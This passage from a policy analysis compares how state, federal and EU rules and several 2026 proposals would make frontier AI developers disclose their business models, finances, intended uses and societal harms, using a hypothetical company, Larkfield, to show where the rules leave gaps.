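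The audits could address a weakness of the other state laws, under which the public mostly has to rely on what developers say about themselves. But this is a safety law, and confirming that a company follows its safety procedures doesn't show whether it described its commercial aims honestly.

There is no equivalent federal law. Mintz reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary pre-release framework for frontier models.

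### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to explain more about what their models are for, but not to the public:

| Who receives it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used to train the model |
| Companies that build the model into their own products | The tasks the model "is intended to perform", the kinds of systems it can go into, its acceptable use policy and its license |
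| Regulators, on request | The same information about purpose, plus details of training, computing power and energy consumption |

This division makes sense if disclosure is meant to help companies use a model safely. A hospital software firm needs to know whether a developer designed its model for medical questions. But a nurses' union that wants to know which jobs the developer is targeting has no right to see the same document.

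The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code includes a standard form with an entry for intended uses, where a company can describe either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts. A company that describes only restricted uses can complete the form without naming any product it hopes to sell.

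The code requires more for the most capable models. Developers that sign its safety chapter must report to the European Commission's AI Office how a model has been used and how they expect people to use it, including whether it helps develop or test other models. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring an account of a developer's internal plans. The full report is confidential, and the developer publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

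The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", which could in principle cover mass unemployment. But the four risks the code specifically tells developers to assess are loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the Act's rules for these models requires a developer to publish its revenue or forecast its effect on employment.

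### What the main proposals cover

Four proposals would add different information. Two are bills in the US Senate, one is a set of reforms from the AI Disclosures Project, and one is Chakravorti's idea of a separate statement about risks to the public. The table compares them with the existing laws:

| Information | SB 53 and similar state laws | EU rules | AUDIT AI Act | September Senate bill | AI Disclosures Project | Public Risk Statement |
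|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | Absent | Absent | Public in part | Unclear | Public if material | Absent |
| Finances | Absent | Absent | Public in part | Unclear | Public | Absent |
| Intended uses | Public | Confidential | Absent | Unclear | Public if material | Absent |
| Effects on society | Public for catastrophic risks | Mostly confidential | Absent | Unclear | Public if material | Public |

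Only the Public Risk Statement would clearly cover harm that costs the developer nothing. The job-reporting bill that Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in 2025 would also reveal some of this harm, but the reports would come from employers after they had cut jobs.

### The AUDIT AI Act

Warner and three other senators introduced the AUDIT AI Act on November 19, 2026, according to a Warner news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would have the SEC write rules on how listed companies report the financing behind their AI spending. IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) reports that companies outside the financial industry would have to identify the separate entities they use to finance AI infrastructure and disclose related leases and guarantees.

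Suppose a listed cloud company wants a $20 billion data center to serve Larkfield. It sets up a joint venture with an investment fund. The cloud company puts in $1 billion, the fund puts in $4 billion, and the venture borrows the other $15 billion. The cloud company promises the lenders that it will cover up to $10 billion of their losses if it stops renting the building. It could therefore lose $11 billion, but its balance sheet might show little more than the $1 billion stake.

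Under the bill, the cloud company would have to identify the venture and the guarantee. The SEC could also require it to state how much the venture had borrowed and name the main companies involved, perhaps including Larkfield. US accounting rules already require companies to describe large guarantees and their exposure to ventures like this, but often let them group similar arrangements together. The bill's main benefit would therefore be showing investors which arrangements depend on AI.

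The bill would also add a standard section on AI risk to the annual reports of companies with significant exposure to AI. The section would cover dependence on other companies' models, reliance on a few suppliers of computing power, changes in the cost of training and running models, and liability over data rights. These facts would help outsiders understand a company's business model, but they all concern risks to the company.

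The governance rules are less demanding. A company would have to disclose whether it has an AI policy and a board committee that oversees AI, and explain why if it doesn't. The committee could be an existing one with wider duties. *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that companies with a policy would have to publish it.

The most valuable part of the proposal might be an SEC study of whether companies should report AI revenue and capital spending separately. The study wouldn't oblige the SEC to change anything, but if the SEC later required separate reporting, investors would no longer have to estimate how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

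The bill's biggest gap is that it leaves out private companies. Suppose Larkfield is still private and has promised $60 billion to listed suppliers and $40 billion to private ones. Even if every listed supplier reported its contracts in full, outsiders wouldn't see the $40 billion promised to private suppliers. They also wouldn't know Larkfield's revenue, so they couldn't judge whether it could pay. Similarly, the bill would reveal more about Microsoft's arrangements with OpenAI, but not OpenAI's own accounts.

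The exemption for financial companies leaves another gap. Banks and investment funds lend much of the money for data centers, and Warner has said he worries that a setback in AI investment could spread through the economy. Readers could learn from a cloud company's report how much a venture had borrowed, but a bank would not have to list all its loans to such ventures.

Faisal reports that the released draft had no bill number and that Warner wanted to pass AI safety legislation first. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the senators will probably have to introduce the bill again. Once the bill became law, the SEC would have 180 days to write the rules. Investors are therefore unlikely to see the new risk section before 2028.

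### Disclosure enforced by the consumer protection agency

An AI transparency bill from a second bipartisan group of senators would have a different regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 24 that Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford were introducing the bill that day.

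The choice of regulator could matter a good deal. The FTC can act against private companies as well as listed ones, so an FTC rule could apply to OpenAI while the company is still private. The rule could also cover what a company tells users, whether or not that information would matter to investors.

But "transparency" in an AI bill often means information about the model, and a developer could describe its training data in detail without revealing whether it planned to sell advertising. A separate House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would have the FTC set requirements for public information about training data and algorithms. Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said it would give people some insight into how companies train and test their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Beyer and two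 colleagues introduced the bill in March, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

If the Senate bill has a similar focus, it will do little for commercial transparency. It would help only if it required "certain AI companies" to describe their business as well as their models. Even then, because the FTC is a consumer agency, disclosure about products would fit its role better than disclosure about spending commitments or unemployment.

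Other lawmakers have proposed narrower rules that would each reveal one part of a business. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a proposal from Representative Seth Magaziner, would require AI tools to tell users when a response includes sponsored content. The August text leaves the bill number and committee blank. A label would help users when an advertiser might be influencing the answer, which an annual report can't do. But it wouldn't show how much the company depends on advertising or whether that dependence is changing the rest of the product.

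Warner has also proposed disclosure about the physical effects of AI. In July, the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which would require large AI data centers to publish information such as their energy and water use. Towns could use these figures when deciding on a new data center. The figures would cover burdens that people bear whether or not they own shares, but this approach works best for effects that a meter can measure.

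### The AI Disclosures Project's reforms

The AI Disclosures Project has the broadest plan for the financial side. Strauss and O'Reilly call for four reforms:

1. The SEC would issue guidance on which AI activities and risks are material.
2. Companies would report material AI incidents on Form 8-K and describe how they manage AI in their annual reports.
3. The SEC would bring more cases over fraud and AI washing.
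4. Large private companies would find it harder to avoid public reporting.

The guidance would give examples of material incidents, such as a major outage or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Strauss and colleagues stress that a change to an AI model would not by itself trigger a report. For example, a bank would not have to report switching to a new model for pricing loans, but it might have to report that the model had mispriced them.

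In its annual report, a company would explain how it uses AI, who is accountable, how it tests its systems and what it does when they fail. It would also name important dependencies, such as reliance on a single cloud provider. Strauss and colleagues want companies to tag these facts in a machine-readable format so analysts can compare thousands of reports.

They would also have companies watch for unusual changes in certain figures to help decide whether an event is material. These include the time people spend on a platform and how often users get around a model's safeguards. Companies would mainly use the figures internally, so the public would see them only if they indicated something material.

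Strauss and colleagues base much of this on the SEC's approach to cyberattacks. They say companies now report such attacks faster and in more comparable ways, and that earlier guidance had prepared them for the SEC's binding rules. But SEC staff issued that guidance in 2011, and the rules came only in 2023. If the SEC published AI guidance in 2027 and took as long to make binding rules, the rules would arrive in 2039.

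Materiality is the main limit on how well the plan would protect the public. Suppose Larkfield is listed, has $20 billion in annual revenue and expects one of its products to eliminate 50,000 jobs that pay $60,000 each. Those workers would initially lose $3 billion a year in wages. Larkfield's only likely cost would be a new $400 million tax, which has a 5 percent chance of being imposed. That is an expected loss of $20 million, or 0.1 percent of its revenue, so its lawyers could reasonably decide that investors don't need to know about the tax. If Larkfield expected large sales from replacing those workers, it might have to disclose the product's importance to its revenue, but still not the number of jobs it expected to eliminate.

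Strauss and O'Reilly accept that "no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk." Their plan is a good way to learn how AI affects a company, but not how the company affects other people.

Unlike the AUDIT AI Act, the plan would also cover private developers. Companies would have to count each investor in a pooled vehicle separately and could exclude fewer employees from the count. That would put Larkfield far above the limit for staying private. Strauss and colleagues also suggest requiring a company to report publicly once it has raised a set amount privately, for example $1 billion over its lifetime. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

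A cap that low would affect many companies outside AI. Strauss and O'Reilly mention Stripe, a payments company, and Databricks, a data company, as large private firms that disclose too little. Someone who agrees that OpenAI should publish its accounts may not want the same rule for every company that raises $1 billion to develop a drug or build a factory. A higher limit would cover the frontier developers and exempt most other companies. The SEC could also require companies to count the investors behind pooled vehicles by changing its own rule, without waiting for Congress.

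The SEC, however, is moving to reduce disclosure requirements. Under the plan Venable describes, only companies with at least $2 billion in publicly traded shares and 60 consecutive months of reporting would face the full requirements. Others could generally disclose less and would not need an auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so it could qualify for these reduced requirements until late 2031, regardless of its size.

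If the SEC also lets companies drop quarterly reports, Strauss and O'Reilly want those companies to disclose more in their annual reports and when significant events occur. Otherwise, investors in a company like Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled in a single quarter, could wait months longer to learn that its growth had slowed.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended to the SEC that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report important uses of it, both within the company and in consumer products. The SEC "responded tepidly", according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*.

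Enforcement has the best immediate prospects of any reform because it needs no new rule. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) reported in November that the SEC was scrutinizing what AI companies disclose. But the AI-washing cases show that enforcement does little about companies that are merely vague.

### A second document for the public

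Chakravorti starts with the harms that a materiality test misses. He writes that the first modern prospectuses were a response to the railway manias, when investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. He thinks AI calls for a similar document for everyone else, and suggests that Anthropic file a Public Risk Statement. He argues that the law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

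One part of the statement would cover workers and the supervision of AI. Chakravorti wants to know who checks an AI system's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that this matters to shareholders too, because a company can exaggerate the productivity gains from AI by ignoring the cost of checking.

A company writing about its own harms may produce boilerplate. Larkfield could write that "customers may sometimes rely too heavily on our products", which is true but uninformative. A more useful entry would give figures: "In a sample of 1,000 decisions, customers' staff had an average of 40 seconds to check each one. They overruled the AI ten times. Independent experts found 40 errors."

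A reader could work out from the second version that the staff caught at most a quarter of the errors, which is why Larkfield's lawyers would prefer the first. Anthropic already treats its public statements about risk as a legal danger, and a document devoted to harm would add to that danger.

Experience with annual reports suggests that lawyers would often win this argument. Jaworski and Sutton found few substantive warnings in the reports of UK-listed companies that named AI as a risk. Those companies were writing for investors, who can sell their shares if they dislike what they read. People harmed by a product they didn't choose have even less power to demand a better answer.

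The legal basis is also narrow, because Delaware's duty applies only to public benefit corporations and lets the board choose how to measure success. Google and Meta have no such duty, and a company can give up its public benefit status, as xAI did. Anthropic could adopt the statement voluntarily, but if only the most willing companies published their harms, they might look worse than competitors that published nothing.

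A law could address some of these problems by requiring every large developer to answer the same questions, provide figures, and have its answers independently checked. Illinois's audit requirement is a possible model, though auditors would need access to the developer's customers as well as the developer.
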